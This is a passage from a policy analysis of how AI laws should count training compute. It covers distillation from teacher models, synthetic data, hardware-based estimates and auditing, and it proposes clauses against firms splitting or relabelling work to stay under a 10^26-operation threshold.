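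Developers often can't get the teacher's full list of probabilities, or can get it only at high cost. *Learning beyond Teacher* (2026) explains that they therefore commonly have the teacher generate answers and fine-tune the student on them. These answers are synthetic data, which developers can also use in pre-training.

Recent models are also trained with on-policy distillation, in which the student model generates text and the teacher model scores it. *OneReason Technical Report* (2026) describes a version in which the teacher returns one number per token, the probability it would have given to the token the student chose. This trains the student to correct its own mistakes rather than copy another model's answers.

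The methods differ in how much work the teacher does. Here Nₜ and Nₛ are the active parameters of the teacher and the student:

| Method | Teacher's operations | Student's operations |
|---|---|---|
| Soft labels | 2Nₜ per training token | 6Nₛ per training token |
| Generated text | 2Nₜ per token written, kept or not | 6Nₛ per token kept |
| On-policy distillation | 2Nₜ per token the student writes | 8Nₛ per token |

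When a teacher model produces soft labels for every token the student trains on, it performs 2Nₜ operations per token, and training the student takes 6Nₛ, where Nₜ and Nₛ are the models' parameter counts. The teacher therefore performs Nₜ/(3Nₛ) times as many operations as the student's training, which is more than three times as many if the teacher is ten times the student's size.

### How much compute a student saves

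A student takes less compute to train because it is usually smaller, which reduces the compute needed per token, and because it learns more from each token. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 40% fewer parameters and 3% of the training compute, according to Epoch AI. In a later experiment that Pistillo and Villalobos cite, the best distilled models matched ordinary ones with 60% less compute. They also cite MiniMA, which its developers distilled from a 7-billion-parameter Llama model using a fiftieth of the compute.

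Training on synthetic data can produce large gains on narrow tasks. Erben and colleagues report that a model with 1.3 billion parameters improved from 45% to 68% on a test of school mathematics after fine-tuning on synthetic data, which used about 2% as much compute as its original training. They add that small models like this one seem less flexible across subjects than larger ones.

Developers of current models seldom publish a matched comparison, so the size of the saving at the frontier is uncertain. The practice is common, however. Meta distilled the small and mid-sized Llama 4 models from a larger one called Behemoth. Microsoft trained phi-4 partly on text generated by OpenAI's GPT-4o. Epoch AI estimates that generating phi-4's synthetic data took about 25% as much compute as its pre-training, but calls phi-4 a relatively extreme case.

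The most careful recent evidence comes from Busbridge and colleagues, mostly at Apple, who trained teacher and student models with between 143 million and 12.6 billion parameters. They found that distillation produces a better student than ordinary training, up to a certain amount of student compute, if the teacher already exists or will be used to train many students. If a developer has to train a teacher for only one student, it gets a better student by using all the compute for ordinary training. A stronger teacher doesn't always help, because past some point the student can no longer imitate it well.

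Distillation mostly moves compute from the student to the teacher. Training a teacher solely to keep one student under a threshold wastes compute, but a developer may still do it if the teacher's compute doesn't count toward the threshold.

### Four rules for one student

Suppose a developer trains a student model with 5 × 10^25 operations. The teacher model uses another 2 × 10^25 to generate or label the student's training data, and training the teacher took 3 × 10^26.

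- Counting only the student's training gives 5 × 10^25.
- Adding the teacher's forward passes gives 7 × 10^25.
- Adding the teacher's training as well gives 3.7 × 10^26.
- A separate trigger for students of covered models doesn't need a sum. The law covers the student because its teacher is above 10^26, usually subject to a minimum size for the student.

If the 60% saving is right, the student is about as capable as an ordinary model trained with 5 × 10^25 / 0.4, or 1.25 × 10^26, operations. The two lower totals understate that figure and the highest overstates it by a factor of three, so none of them is a good measure of what the student can do.

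The organisations that have proposed counting rules disagree about this example:

| Source | Soft labels | Generated text | Teacher's training | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | Not addressed | Not addressed | Out, by implication | Probably 5 × 10^25 |
| Erben and colleagues | In | Out | Out | 7 × 10^25 with soft labels, 5 × 10^25 with text |
| European Commission | In, under the general test | In, unless public | Out | 7 × 10^25, or 5 × 10^25 if the data is public |
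| Casper and colleagues | In | In | In, unless others released the teacher openly | 3.7 × 10^26 |

How much the answer matters depends on who trained the teacher. Pistillo and Villalobos worry about an "incognito" teacher, which a company trains above the threshold, never releases, and uses to make a student below it. New York's amended law, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, already deals with part of this. It defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained or begun to train a frontier model, whether or not they release it, and requires large frontier developers to report on the risks of using their models internally. The company with the hidden teacher therefore avoids only the duties attached to releasing the student, such as publishing a transparency report. A company that distils someone else's teacher may have no duties.

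### Soft labels, generated text and public data

Erben and colleagues count soft labels but leave out synthetic text, which they treat as reusable material like any other dataset. They say an auditor would struggle to find the synthetic parts of a dataset or identify which model generated them. They also want to treat a company that generates its own data the same as one that buys it.

The distinction is weak. A fixed teacher reading a fixed text gives the same probabilities whichever student uses them, so a developer can store and reuse soft labels as easily as text. By their own test, only on-policy distillation clearly qualifies, because the teacher scores what that particular student wrote. Their rule would also let the developer in the example cut 2 × 10^25 operations from its count by switching from soft labels to text.

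The Commission's approach is better. The AI Act's Recital 111 lists synthetic data generation among the activities to include, and the guidelines exempt only publicly accessible synthetic data, because it may be impossible to distinguish from other public text. The exemption makes sense for text collected from the web, but it applies no matter who generated the data, so a developer could publish its own synthetic data and stop counting the operations used to generate it. This would give its competitors free training material, but a company slightly over the threshold might accept that. A binding rule should exempt public synthetic data only when someone else generated it.

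The rule can count the operations used to generate synthetic data whether a company makes the data or buys it. A company that orders a private synthetic dataset would include the operations its supplier used, and could require the supplier to state them in the contract.

### The objection that tracking is unworkable

The industry submission *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act* asks the Commission to drop the synthetic-data requirement. It argues that developers rarely use a whole synthetic dataset in the final training mixture, and that isolating the compute behind the part they do use is "technically infeasible". Erben and colleagues also note that there is no standard amount of compute per sample, because one developer may keep the best of ten answers and another the best of a hundred.

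The variation is real, but it isn't a reason to leave generation out. A developer that writes a hundred answers to keep one has done more work than a developer that writes ten, and the count is supposed to record work. A rule can also divide the total without tracing individual samples. If a model with 200 billion active parameters writes 10 trillion tokens, it performs

2 × (2 × 10^11) × 10^13 = 4 × 10^24 operations

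If the developer keeps 2 trillion of those tokens, each kept token accounts for 2 × 10^12 operations, including its share of the operations used to generate the discarded tokens. Training a model on half the kept data adds 2 × 10^24 operations to that model's count. The developer needs to know how many tokens it generated, how many it kept and used, and the size of the model that generated them.

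The same method works for newer kinds of synthetic material. Epoch AI notes that Kimi K2's developers used models to generate whole practice environments, with tasks, tool descriptions and grading criteria, and that current counting rules don't capture this neatly. A model still performs about 2N operations per token it reads or writes, whatever the text is for.

The objection is strongest for old data. A company may have a synthetic dataset from three years ago and no record of how much it discarded. The agency should accept a reasonable estimate for data generated before the rule and require records for data generated afterwards. The estimate's accuracy matters only when counting generation could push a developer over the threshold. At phi-4's ratio of 25%, that happens only if the developer's own training used between 8 × 10^25 and 10^26 operations.

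### The teacher's own training

Casper and colleagues would count the teacher's training because developers could otherwise move much of a project's compute into an exempt activity. Their example is DeepSeek-V3, which learned from DeepSeek-R1. DeepSeek reported direct costs of less than $6 million for V3, excluding the teacher's cost. Casper and colleagues conclude that the true cost was much higher.

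The example is weaker than it looks because DeepSeek built R1, the teacher, on the base model of V3, the student, so V3's total already includes most of R1's compute. V3's pre-training took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. If R1's later training stages made up 20% of its total, they took about 8 × 10^23 operations, and adding them brings V3 to roughly 4.1 × 10^24. Adding all of R1's compute instead would count the base model twice and give 7.4 × 10^24.

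Still, teachers that share the student's base can hide a lot of training. *Motif 3* (2026) describes a model whose developer trained seven specialist teachers, six of them with reinforcement learning, and then distilled all seven into one student. Suppose another developer did this with a base of 6 × 10^25 operations, 1 × 10^25 for each specialist and 5 × 10^24 for the final distillation. Leaving aside the teachers' forward passes, the totals are:

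- 6.5 × 10^25 if the rule ignores the specialists' training
- 1.35 × 10^26 if it counts the base once and adds each specialist's further training
- 5.55 × 10^26 if it adds each teacher's full history, which counts the base eight times

If the developer had averaged the specialists' parameters instead, the previous section's rule for joined models would give a count of 1.3 × 10^26 operations. The developer shouldn't be able to halve that count by distilling the specialists. The Commission's exclusion would allow this, because it leaves out the training of every teacher, even an earlier version of the same model. A better rule would count the teacher's further training whenever teacher and student share a base and the teacher contributes materially to the student. A developer could avoid this rule by training the student from a separate base, but that would take another 6 × 10^25 operations.

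A general-purpose teacher with its own base model is different, because any use of it would add all the compute used to train both the teacher and its base. If a university fine-tuned a small model on ten thousand answers from the teacher in the main example, counting the teacher's training would put the small model above 3 × 10^26 operations. The 10^26 threshold would no longer separate large training runs from small ones for anyone who used a strong teacher.

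Dividing the teacher's training compute equally among its students doesn't solve this. With nine students like the one in the example, each is assigned a ninth of 3 × 10^26 operations and has a total of about 1.03 × 10^26, which is above the threshold. With eleven, each has about 9.7 × 10^25, which is below it. The developer could therefore remove nine models from the law's coverage by training two more. An early student's count would also change each time the developer used the teacher to train another.

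Double counting means adding the same operations twice to one model's total. Counting the same generated data toward several student models is not double counting, because each student's total records its own history. Similarly, the totals for two releases built on one base model both include the base model's operations.

### The RAISE Act's trigger for distilled models

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), in the version the legislature first passed, covered distilled models with a separate trigger rather than a sum of operations. It defined two kinds of frontier model. The first was a model trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost above $100 million. The second was a model that a developer made by "applying knowledge distillation" to a model of the first kind, at a compute cost above $5 million.

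Erben and colleagues estimate that 10^25 operations cost about $7 million, so $5 million buys roughly 7 × 10^24. The student in the main example would have cost about $35 million and its teacher about $210 million, so both would have counted as frontier models.

The safety duties in New York's RAISE bill applied only to a "large developer", which had to have spent more than $100 million in total on training frontier models. The law firm Burgher Gray's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026) misreads the bill when it objects that the distillation trigger would have caught startups, such as one with $30 million in capital that spends $5 million on distillation. That startup would have owned a frontier model but had no safety duties.

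The weaknesses were in the definition of distillation. It covered only "supervised learning", so a developer could have argued that it excluded on-policy distillation, which borrows methods from reinforcement learning. The teacher had to be larger than the student, which excluded teachers of equal size and left it unclear how to compare mixture-of-experts models. The student had to have "similar or equivalent" capabilities, which a developer could have disputed in either direction. The teacher also had to meet the main definition of a frontier model, so a model distilled from another distilled model was not covered.

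Governor Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 but wrote in a memorandum that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). A later amendment repealed the whole article, including the trigger, and replaced it with California's definition, which doesn't mention distillation. Under that definition, a soft-label teacher's forward passes might still count as "computing for the original training run" because they happen during the run, but the teacher's own training almost certainly doesn't.

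### Teachers behind an interface and open teachers

Many developers can use a strong teacher model only through another firm's interface, which returns text but not the model's size. Casper and colleagues would let these developers estimate the compute from market prices and what they know about the model. This works for forward passes because the developer knows how many tokens it requested and needs to estimate only the number of active parameters. Generating a trillion tokens from a teacher with 200 billion active parameters takes 4 × 10^23 operations, or 0.4% of the threshold. If the teacher is actually three times that size, the share is still only 1.2%. The agency could publish default sizes for well-known closed models and let developers use them.

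To reach the 2 × 10^25 operations in the main example, the same teacher would have to generate 50 trillion tokens. At an assumed price of a dollar per million tokens, that would cost $50 million, and the developer would have invoices on which to base its count.

Estimating a closed teacher's training compute is much harder, and the student's developer has no right to the information. A trigger avoids the problem because it depends only on whether the teacher is covered. Frontier developers in New York will have to publish a transparency report for each new frontier model they deploy, so another firm can usually find out whether a teacher is covered.

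A developer that uses an open teacher runs the model itself, so it can count the forward passes exactly. A rule that never counts a general teacher's training doesn't need Casper and colleagues' exemption for open resources or their exception for a developer's own recent releases. Open teachers would also seldom set off a trigger at present, because none of the open models in the earlier table on active parameters reaches 4 × 10^25 operations in pre-training.

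### What an agency can decide and what needs a statute

An agency with the power to count operations could adopt the forward-pass rule. Writing or labelling training data meets the model clause's test of contributing materially to the finished model's capabilities, and the agency can reasonably treat operations that another firm runs at the developer's request as the developer's own. The same power covers the further training of teachers that share the student's base. The agency should treat a general reward model like a general teacher, counting the operations used to run it but not those used to train it.

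Counting a general teacher's training operations toward the student's total should require a decision by the legislature. If another firm trained the teacher, the student's developer did not perform those operations. If the same firm trained both, the statute's wording might allow counting them, but the threshold would then cover students of almost any size. That would effectively change the threshold, which subsection (d) forbids.

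Both remedies that Pistillo and Villalobos propose are also for the legislature to adopt. One is to cover every student of a teacher above the threshold, however small the student. The other is to divide the threshold by the factor by which distillation reduces compute, which they put at up to ten, so that 10^26 would become 10^25 for distilled models. Unlike the first, the second would cover students whose teachers are just below the threshold. But they derive the factor of ten largely from how much smaller students are than their teachers, and the matched comparison they cite shows a saving of only 2.5 times. At a factor of ten, the student in the main example would count as 5 × 10^26 operations, well above its teacher's total.

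A trigger with a minimum size is the more sensible choice for a legislature that wants to cover students. It could add another subsection to the model clause:

> (h) A foundation model is also a covered model if its count exceeds 10^25 operations and its developer used a covered model, directly or through another person, to write or score more than one-tenth of the tokens in its pre-training or its post-training.

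This rule covers all three methods of distillation and students of students, and doesn't require anyone to compare the sizes or abilities of the teacher and student models. It doesn't apply to a developer whose web data happens to contain some model-written text, because that developer did not use the covered model. It also doesn't apply to the university, because its model is too small.

The one-tenth share is a guess, and "score" would also cover a developer that uses a covered model to grade most of its rollouts, which some legislators may find too broad. If most developers above 10^25 operations rely on covered models for a tenth of their post-training data, (h) has the larger effect of lowering the threshold to 10^25 for most of the industry. Anthropic and Sacks already disagree about what the number should be, and an agency shouldn't settle that dispute by defining distillation.

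## Estimating the count, checking it and stopping avoidance

Once an agency has decided which operations count, each developer has to estimate its total, often before it has finished training. The agency then has to check that estimate, knowing that some developers would save money by staying under the threshold.

### Estimating from chips and time

The formula C = 6ND gives an architecture-based estimate, which works from the model's design and the amount of data. A hardware-based estimate works from the machines instead:

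operations = number of chips × seconds of use × peak speed per chip × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the chips achieve. Take the developer from the first section, with 9 × 10^25 operations of pre-training and 2.25 × 10^25 of reinforcement learning. Suppose it has 30,000 Nvidia H100 chips, each with a peak of 9.89 × 10^14 16-bit operations per second. It pre-trains for 88 days at 40% utilisation and then does reinforcement learning for 58 days at 15%:

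- Pre-training: 30,000 × (7.60 × 10^6) × (9.89 × 10^14) × 0.40 ≈ 9.0 × 10^25
- Reinforcement learning: 30,000 × (5.01 × 10^6) × (9.89 × 10^14) × 0.15 ≈ 2.2 × 10^25

The total is about 1.1 × 10^26. Using 40% for all 146 days would give 1.5 × 10^26, so the developer has to apply the formula to each stage separately. The peak speed also has to match the precision, because an H100 is about twice as fast in 8 bits as in 16. A developer that trained in 8 bits but entered the 16-bit speed would halve its result. When jobs in different formats share the same chips, Erben and colleagues recommend using the peak speed for the shortest format, which may overstate the total.

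The hardware-based estimate covers all the work on the developer's chips, whatever the training method. With the architecture-based estimate, the developer has to remember to add a term for every rollout, search and grading model. But the hardware-based estimate misses work on other companies' chips, such as running a teacher model that the developer accesses through an interface. It also can't distinguish between techniques, so it may include operations that the rule excludes.

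The two estimates can also be less independent than they look. Developers usually calculate utilisation by multiplying the operations the model needs per token by the tokens processed per second, then dividing by the chips' peak speed. Putting that figure into the hardware formula gives 6ND again, with the same omissions. For an independent check, utilisation has to come from counters on the chips or from similar runs. The "GPU utilisation" figure in standard monitoring tools is unsuitable because it is the share of time a chip is busy, and a busy chip may be running at well under half its peak speed.

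### When the two estimates disagree

Erben and colleagues compared the two methods on 23 models whose developers had published enough detail. The estimates differed by a factor of 1.4 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.68, so for some models they probably differed by a factor of two or more. A developer with complete records should be able to estimate more accurately.

The study proposes that developers report both estimates and that the regulator use the geometric mean, which is the square root of their product. If the estimates are 8.5 × 10^25 and 1.19 × 10^26, a factor of 1.4 apart, the geometric mean is 1.006 × 10^26, just over the American threshold. The study's annex instead recommends the harmonic mean, which gives 9.9 × 10^25, just under the threshold, and the study doesn't explain why the two recommendations differ.

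Requiring both estimates is a good idea, but they should not be averaged. If a developer leaves rollouts out of one estimate, the average hides part of the omission. If the hardware-based estimate includes recomputed activations, the average includes part of what the rule excludes. A better rule would use an itemised count of the included operations as the deciding figure and make the developer explain any gap of more than, say, 20% between that count and the hardware-based estimate. For example, a developer with a count of 9 × 10^25 and a hardware-based estimate of 1.2 × 10^26 could show that it had repeated every forward pass to save memory, which would account for the whole difference.

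Erben and colleagues suggest at one point that a more than tenfold gap would be evidence of non-compliance. That test is far too lenient, because a developer could leave out almost nine-tenths of its operations and still pass.

### Errors close to the threshold

The European Commission guidelines let developers use any method that they judge accurate to within 30% of the figure they report. If the United States allowed the same margin, a developer that reported 8 × 10^25 operations might have performed anything from 5.6 × 10^25 to 1.04 × 10^26, so it could be over the threshold while following the guidance. The same is true of any reported figure between about 7.7 × 10^25 and the threshold. A developer that reported up to 1.4 × 10^26 might be below the threshold.

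An agency could apply the law whenever the top of the range exceeds 10^26. This would reward accurate measurement, since a developer with a 5% margin could go up to 9.5 × 10^25 before the law applied. But it would lower the effective threshold to 7.7 × 10^25 for everyone using the full 30%, and subsection (d) of the model clause forbids the agency to change the number through the rule. The best estimate should decide, with a narrower margin near the threshold:

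| Best estimate | What the developer must do |
|---|---|
| Below 7.7 × 10^25 | Keep the estimate and its assumptions, and continue counting |
| 7.7 × 10^25 to 9.5 × 10^25 | Produce a count accurate to within 5% |
| 9.5 × 10^25 to 10^26 | Do the full calculation and send it to the agency |
| Above 10^26 | Comply, unless a full calculation gives 10^26 or less |

The extra accounting is a modest burden. At the earlier estimate of $7 million per 10^25 operations, a developer in the second row has spent more than $50 million on compute.

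A rule should also require developers to compare the unrounded count with the threshold. The Commission asks developers to report two significant figures, so a count of 1.04 × 10^26 would become 1.0 × 10^26, which is not "more than 10^26".

### Forecasts made before training

The Commission expects developers to estimate their total compute before the main pre-training run, because by then they have reserved the chips. If the estimate meets the threshold, they must notify the Commission within two weeks. If it doesn't, they must monitor their compute use throughout the model's life, including after release.

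Erben and colleagues also favour notification when the developer commits its resources to the final run, which they place between a few days and four weeks before training starts. By then the developer has fixed the model's size and run small experiments to predict how the final run will go. Notification during infrastructure planning, 3 to 12 months ahead, would give the regulator more time but would rely on very uncertain figures. Some developers may move to continuous training, with no final run. For these developers, Erben and colleagues suggest notification when the developer commits to a plan that will exceed the threshold within a set period.

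Reinforcement learning is harder to forecast because a developer may continue as long as the model improves. Suppose a developer plans 8.5 × 10^25 operations of pre-training and 10^25 of reinforcement learning, then decides to double the second stage. Its total rises from 9.5 × 10^25 to 1.05 × 10^26. The developer shouldn't be in breach for the months when it reasonably expected to stay under the threshold. It should have to notify the agency within two weeks of changing the plan, and meet any release duties before releasing the model.

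This protection should depend on a written forecast that the developer updates at each stage. Some developers will forecast low on purpose, but the agency can compare their forecasts with their chip reservations. A company that has booked 30,000 chips for 146 days can't plausibly forecast only 88 days of training unless it has other work for the chips.

### Records and what they can prove

Many large companies already log their compute use by project, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. CSET wants NIST and the international standards bodies to write a common accounting standard. Much of the cost of record-keeping would therefore come from converting existing logs to a common format.

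The basic record is an itemised account that an auditor can check. Casper and colleagues want developers to produce one, with reasons for every estimate and exemption. For each stage, it would list the active parameters, tokens, precision, chips, running time and resulting operations, with separate lines for excluded work. An auditor can redo the arithmetic from it but can't use it to find a job that the developer left out.

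An auditor can look for missing jobs by comparing the chip-hours a company logs with the hours available on the chips it owns or rents, then asking about any gap. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes a database in which each entry for a research job lists the chip-hours, chip type, dates, owner, code and data, with links to any jobs it started. Entries for running a model also show whether the output feeds into training. Dean and Larsen designed the database to verify a slowdown in AI research, but a compute count needs most of the same information.

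Logs are less reliable for showing a job's purpose, since an employee can label a training job as an evaluation. Two of the attacks that most worry Dean and Larsen, misclassified work and work on outside chips, can happen without an explicit lie. They argue that stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6% even if a company tried to cheat. Collecting every log would be impractical, because in a cluster of 100,000 chips some hardware fails about every half hour. Erben and colleagues suggest reporting the average number of chips in use, their average utilisation and the total running time. The developer could keep the raw logs for inspection.

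Cloud providers' billing records, which the developer doesn't control, show how many chips a customer rented, for how long and how the chips were connected. Renting tens of thousands of chips on a fast network for several months is a strong sign of a large training run. But the records give only an upper limit on the compute used for training, since the customer may have used some of the time for other work. They are no help when a developer owns its data centres, and are less trustworthy when the developer and the cloud provider are closely connected. Erben and colleagues add that about 75% of data centres are outside Europe, so the Commission would often need another government's cooperation.

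An agency also has to find undeclared training runs. It could require cloud providers to identify their largest customers, or keep a register of large clusters. Executive Order 14110 required companies to report clusters with a peak speed above 10^20 operations per second. At 40% utilisation, a cluster with that peak speed performs 10^26 operations in 29 days. The 30,000 chips in the example have a combined peak of only 3 × 10^19 operations per second, so the order would not have covered them. A register meant to find undeclared runs needs a lower limit.

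Test scores can suggest which compute reports to check. If a model does much better than others with the same reported compute, the developer may have left some operations out of the count, but it may also have better methods or data. A high score justifies questions but isn't evidence of a violation.

Employees may be the only source of evidence about motive, such as why a company moved a training stage to a contractor. They may also know that a second set of logs exists. Erben and colleagues recommend protected channels for whistleblowers, and the AI Act already applies the EU's whistleblower directive to reports of violations. Protection should also cover staff at contractors and cloud providers. But an agency can't rely on anyone coming forward, and it still needs the logs to confirm what a whistleblower reports.

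### How merger and cash-reporting rules deal with avoidance

American law already deals with people who arrange their affairs to stay under a reporting threshold. Under the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act, companies must notify the antitrust agencies before large mergers and wait for a review. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Transactions or devices for avoidance* (2010) requires the agencies to disregard any device used "for the purpose of avoiding the obligation to comply" and to apply the law to the substance of the transaction.

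LegalFix's *Transactions or devices for avoidance* reproduces the examples in the regulation. In one, the owner of twenty hardware stores sells them to a single buyer for more than the $50 million threshold. Instead of filing, the parties sign five contracts for $12 million each and complete them on successive days. Each sale is under the threshold, but the regulation treats them as one sale of $60 million.

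The government has enforced the clause against Canon and Toshiba, which agreed to pay $5 million over a sale they had structured to avoid the Act. The FTC's *Canon Inc., Toshiba Corporation Agree to Pay $5 Million* (2019) quotes the head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, who said a buyer may not "enlist a third party" to buy on its behalf in order to evade the law. The Justice Department put the value of the acquisition at $6.1 billion, so the penalty was less than 0.1% of the price. A clause like this won't deter a large AI developer if the penalty is smaller than the savings from avoidance.

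Banks must report cash transactions above $10,000. Under eCFR's *Aggregation*, several transactions count as one if the bank knows that they are by or for the same person and they total more than $10,000 in one business day. A customer who deposits $6,000 in the morning and $6,000 in the afternoon triggers a report, whatever the reason for the two deposits. If the customer makes the second deposit the next day, the aggregation rule doesn't apply.

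The second rule, eCFR's *Structured transactions*, forbids structuring transactions to evade a report. *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, a manual from the federal bank regulators' joint council (FFIEC), defines structuring to cover transactions of any amount, on one or more days and at one or more institutions. The customer who waits a day breaks this rule if the purpose was to avoid the report.

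The aggregation rule is easy to apply, but people can avoid it by waiting. The structuring rule has no time limit, but the government has to prove a motive. A compute law can use both approaches, with one change. A single transaction of any size can count as structuring, so copying that rule directly would forbid a developer to stop at 9.9 × 10^25 operations in order to avoid the law. The merger clause is a better model for a general clause on compute because it doesn't go that far. A sale that is really worth less than the threshold is below it in substance, so the clause doesn't cover it.

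### Splitting the work between firms

The first way to stay under a compute threshold is to divide the training among several companies. The count already includes earlier training by other firms, but splitting can still leave nobody responsible. Suppose a company trains a model with 9.5 × 10^25 operations, and three of its subsidiaries then each add 9 × 10^24, for a total of 1.22 × 10^26. Subsection (g) makes a later firm responsible only if its own further training exceeds 10^25 operations, and none of the subsidiaries reaches that figure.

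Treating companies under common control as one person solves this. *16 C.F.R. Part 801* does so for mergers by defining a "person" as the ultimate parent and everything it controls. The three subsidiaries and the original developer would then count as one person, which has trained a model above the threshold. Merger law doesn't combine companies merely because the same foreign state controls them, but a compute law may need to.

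Common control doesn't cover independent firms that work together. The Commission treats further development "on behalf of the provider" as part of the same model, and Casper and colleagues extend the word "developer" to companies in a formal partnership. A rule should take the same approach when firms have agreed to build a model together, or when one trains a model for another.

Honest companies would have to collect figures from subsidiaries and write reporting terms into their contracts. The rule shouldn't count a cloud provider together with its customers, or a model's developer together with everyone who later fine-tunes the model, because they have no joint plan to develop a model.

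Splitting a run among several cloud providers is simpler to deal with. No single provider can see the whole run, but the developer's account must list every provider, and the agency can ask each one about its part of the run.

### Releasing a base model and resuming from it

The exemption that Casper and colleagues propose for open models is easiest to abuse when a developer builds on its own release. Suppose a developer publishes a base model trained with 8 × 10^25 operations, then uses another 6 × 10^25 to build a new model from it. The true total is 1.4 × 10^26, but only 6 × 10^25 would count under the exemption, unless the developer released the base model within roughly six months before starting work on the new one.

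Six months is a long delay in this industry, since the largest training runs double in size in that time at the growth rate used earlier. A leading developer would probably not wait, but one already behind might. A developer could also dispute when work on the new model began.

The problem doesn't arise if the operations used to train a model's parameters count toward any later model built from them, as the earlier section on training stages recommends. Publishing a model then doesn't change the count, and the rule needs no time limit. This adds little work for honest developers, because a company that returns to its own model should already have the figures. If a legislature still wants an exemption for open models, it should permanently exclude the developer's own releases, since the main practical reason for the exemption is that other people's models are hard to trace.

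Pistillo and Villalobos describe a related technique, model expansion, in which a developer enlarges a trained model and continues training it. They estimate that this saves 20% to 76% of the compute, and they want regulators to take the saving into account. A count should include the operations used to train the smaller model but not the operations saved, because nobody performed them.

### Relabelling stages

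If a rule excludes an activity, developers have a reason to label other work as that activity. A developer at 9 × 10^25 operations might run another 2 × 10^25 of "evaluations", which the rule excludes, and then train on the transcripts. Those evaluations were in substance rollouts, so the total is at least 1.1 × 10^26.

The rule should count the operations that produced any output the developer trains on, whatever their label. Dean and Larsen give the example of a company that uses 2% of its compute to serve customers whose conversations later feed back into its research and training. The rule would count the operations that produced the conversations the company trains on.

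Honest developers would have to track the use of stored text, sometimes for years. The agency can make this easier by accepting the estimate of 2N operations per token when the original log no longer exists. It can also set a safe harbour for ordinary testing, so that developers don't have to count testing operations if they keep the evaluation transcripts out of their training data.

### Stopping just short

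A developer that stops at 9.8 × 10^25 operations has not avoided the law in any objectionable sense. A threshold is meant to exempt smaller projects, and the developer has given up whatever the extra training would have added. The agency should check the count and take no further action.

The count has to continue after release. If the same developer later updates the model with another 3 × 10^24 operations, the total becomes 1.01 × 10^26 and the law applies from then on. This burdens developers near the threshold, who have to record even small updates for as long as they maintain the model.

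If many models stop just below 10^26 operations, the legislature may want to lower the threshold. The agency could collect annual counts from developers whose models exceed 7.7 × 10^25 operations and publish how many models fall between that figure and 10^26, without naming them. Low precision and distillation can also keep a count down, but the rules in the earlier sections already cover them.

### A general clause or detailed rules

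With detailed rules, developers know in advance what to count, and an agency can enforce the rules without proving a motive. But developers can also see exactly where the gaps are. A general clause can cover a method that nobody foresaw, though it makes the law less predictable.

The merger rules date from 1978, and people still argue about what the general clause covers. HSF Kramer's *When Is a Transaction That Avoids HSR a Transaction for Avoidance* (2026) discusses a letter that Senators Elizabeth Warren and Richard Blumenthal sent to Nvidia in March 2026. Nvidia had licensed technology from the chip designer Groq and agreed to hire its key employees instead of buying the company, and apparently neither company had notified the antitrust agencies. The senators suggested the arrangement might be a device for avoidance. Nvidia could answer that a non-exclusive licence differs in substance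 from an acquisition.

Tax law tries to reduce this uncertainty by looking for a genuine business reason. The partnership rule in Tax Notes' *Anti-abuse rule*, for example, requires a "substantial business purpose". That test would catch very little avoidance in AI development, because a company can nearly always find a technical reason to use a contractor or divide a run. Asking what the firms built together is more useful.

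The best arrangement is to rely on detailed rules for the known methods and keep a general clause for the rest. The model clause could add:

> (i) In this section, persons under common control are one person. If a person performs operations for another under an agreement to develop a model, those operations are also the other person's operations.
>
> (j) If a person enters into an arrangement mainly to keep a model's count, or a person's share of it, at or below a number in this section, the Agency shall count the operations according to the substance of the arrangement, not its form. This subsection does not apply to a decision to perform fewer operations, or to conduct that the rule under subsection (b) expressly permits.

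The last sentence of (j) protects developers that stop short of the threshold and those that use a safe harbour. The subsection only lets the agency treat divided or disguised work as if the developer had done it openly, so the agency can't add a kind of operation that the rule excludes. The merger clause is in an agency regulation, but since *Loper Bright* a legislature would be wiser to put (j) in the statute.

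Developers will still face cases that they can't settle from the text. The agency should let them describe a planned arrangement in confidence, and it should give them a binding answer within, say, 30 days. This would take staff time, and some developers would use the process to find out how far they could go. But the agency would learn about new methods before developers used them. It could also publish its answers without names and turn the common ones into detailed rules.

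## How counting rules can move the threshold, and how to prevent it

The agency, like developers, can change whether a model falls under the law. It can do this by rewriting the counting rule, even if developers change nothing.

### One project under eight rules

Suppose a developer trains a mixture-of-experts model with 100 billion active parameters and 1.5 trillion in total. It trains in 8-bit arithmetic on 40 trillion tokens, and the model learns partly from a teacher that took 3 × 10^26 operations to train. Assume that the teacher is a dense model trained in 16 bits, so its own figure is the same under every rule. With active parameters and equal counting, the student's training takes

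6 × (10^11) × (4 × 10^13) = 2.4 × 10^25 operations

Three choices about the count then give eight possible totals:

| Parameters and precision | Teacher's training left out | Teacher's training added |
|---|---|---|
| Active parameters, weighted by bits | 1.2 × 10^25 | 3.1 × 10^26 |
| Active parameters, counted equally | 2.4 × 10^25 | 3.2 × 10^26 |
| Total parameters, weighted by bits | 1.8 × 10^26 | 4.8 × 10^26 |
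| Total parameters, counted equally | 3.6 × 10^26 | 6.6 × 10^26 |

The highest of the eight totals is 55 times the lowest, and only two are below 10^26. Weighting by bits halves the student's own operations, while using total parameters multiplies them by 15. Adding the teacher's training puts the project over the threshold whatever the agency decides about the other counting rules.

The effective threshold, measured in the operations the student's training actually takes, moves just as far. It is 2 × 10^26 under the most lenient rule and about 6.7 × 10^24 with total parameters and equal counting. If the teacher's training counts, the threshold is zero, because the law then covers every student of this teacher, however small.

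Earlier sections argued against most of these rules, but an agency could defend any of them in a rulemaking notice. It could point out that unused experts hold knowledge, that weighting by bits tracks chip time, and that the teacher's training contributed to the student. If a statute sets the threshold at 10^26 operations but puts no conditions on how the agency counts them, the agency controls the threshold in practice.

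Even the rules that the earlier sections recommended leave something to fight over. They exclude the teacher's training but include its forward passes. If this teacher has a trillion parameters and labelled every token the student trained on, the forward passes come to

2 × (10^12) × (4 × 10^13) = 8 × 10^25 operations

and the project's total is 1.04 × 10^26, just over the threshold. If the teacher labelled only a quarter of the tokens, the total is 4.4 × 10^25.

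### Fuel economy and the 1975 test

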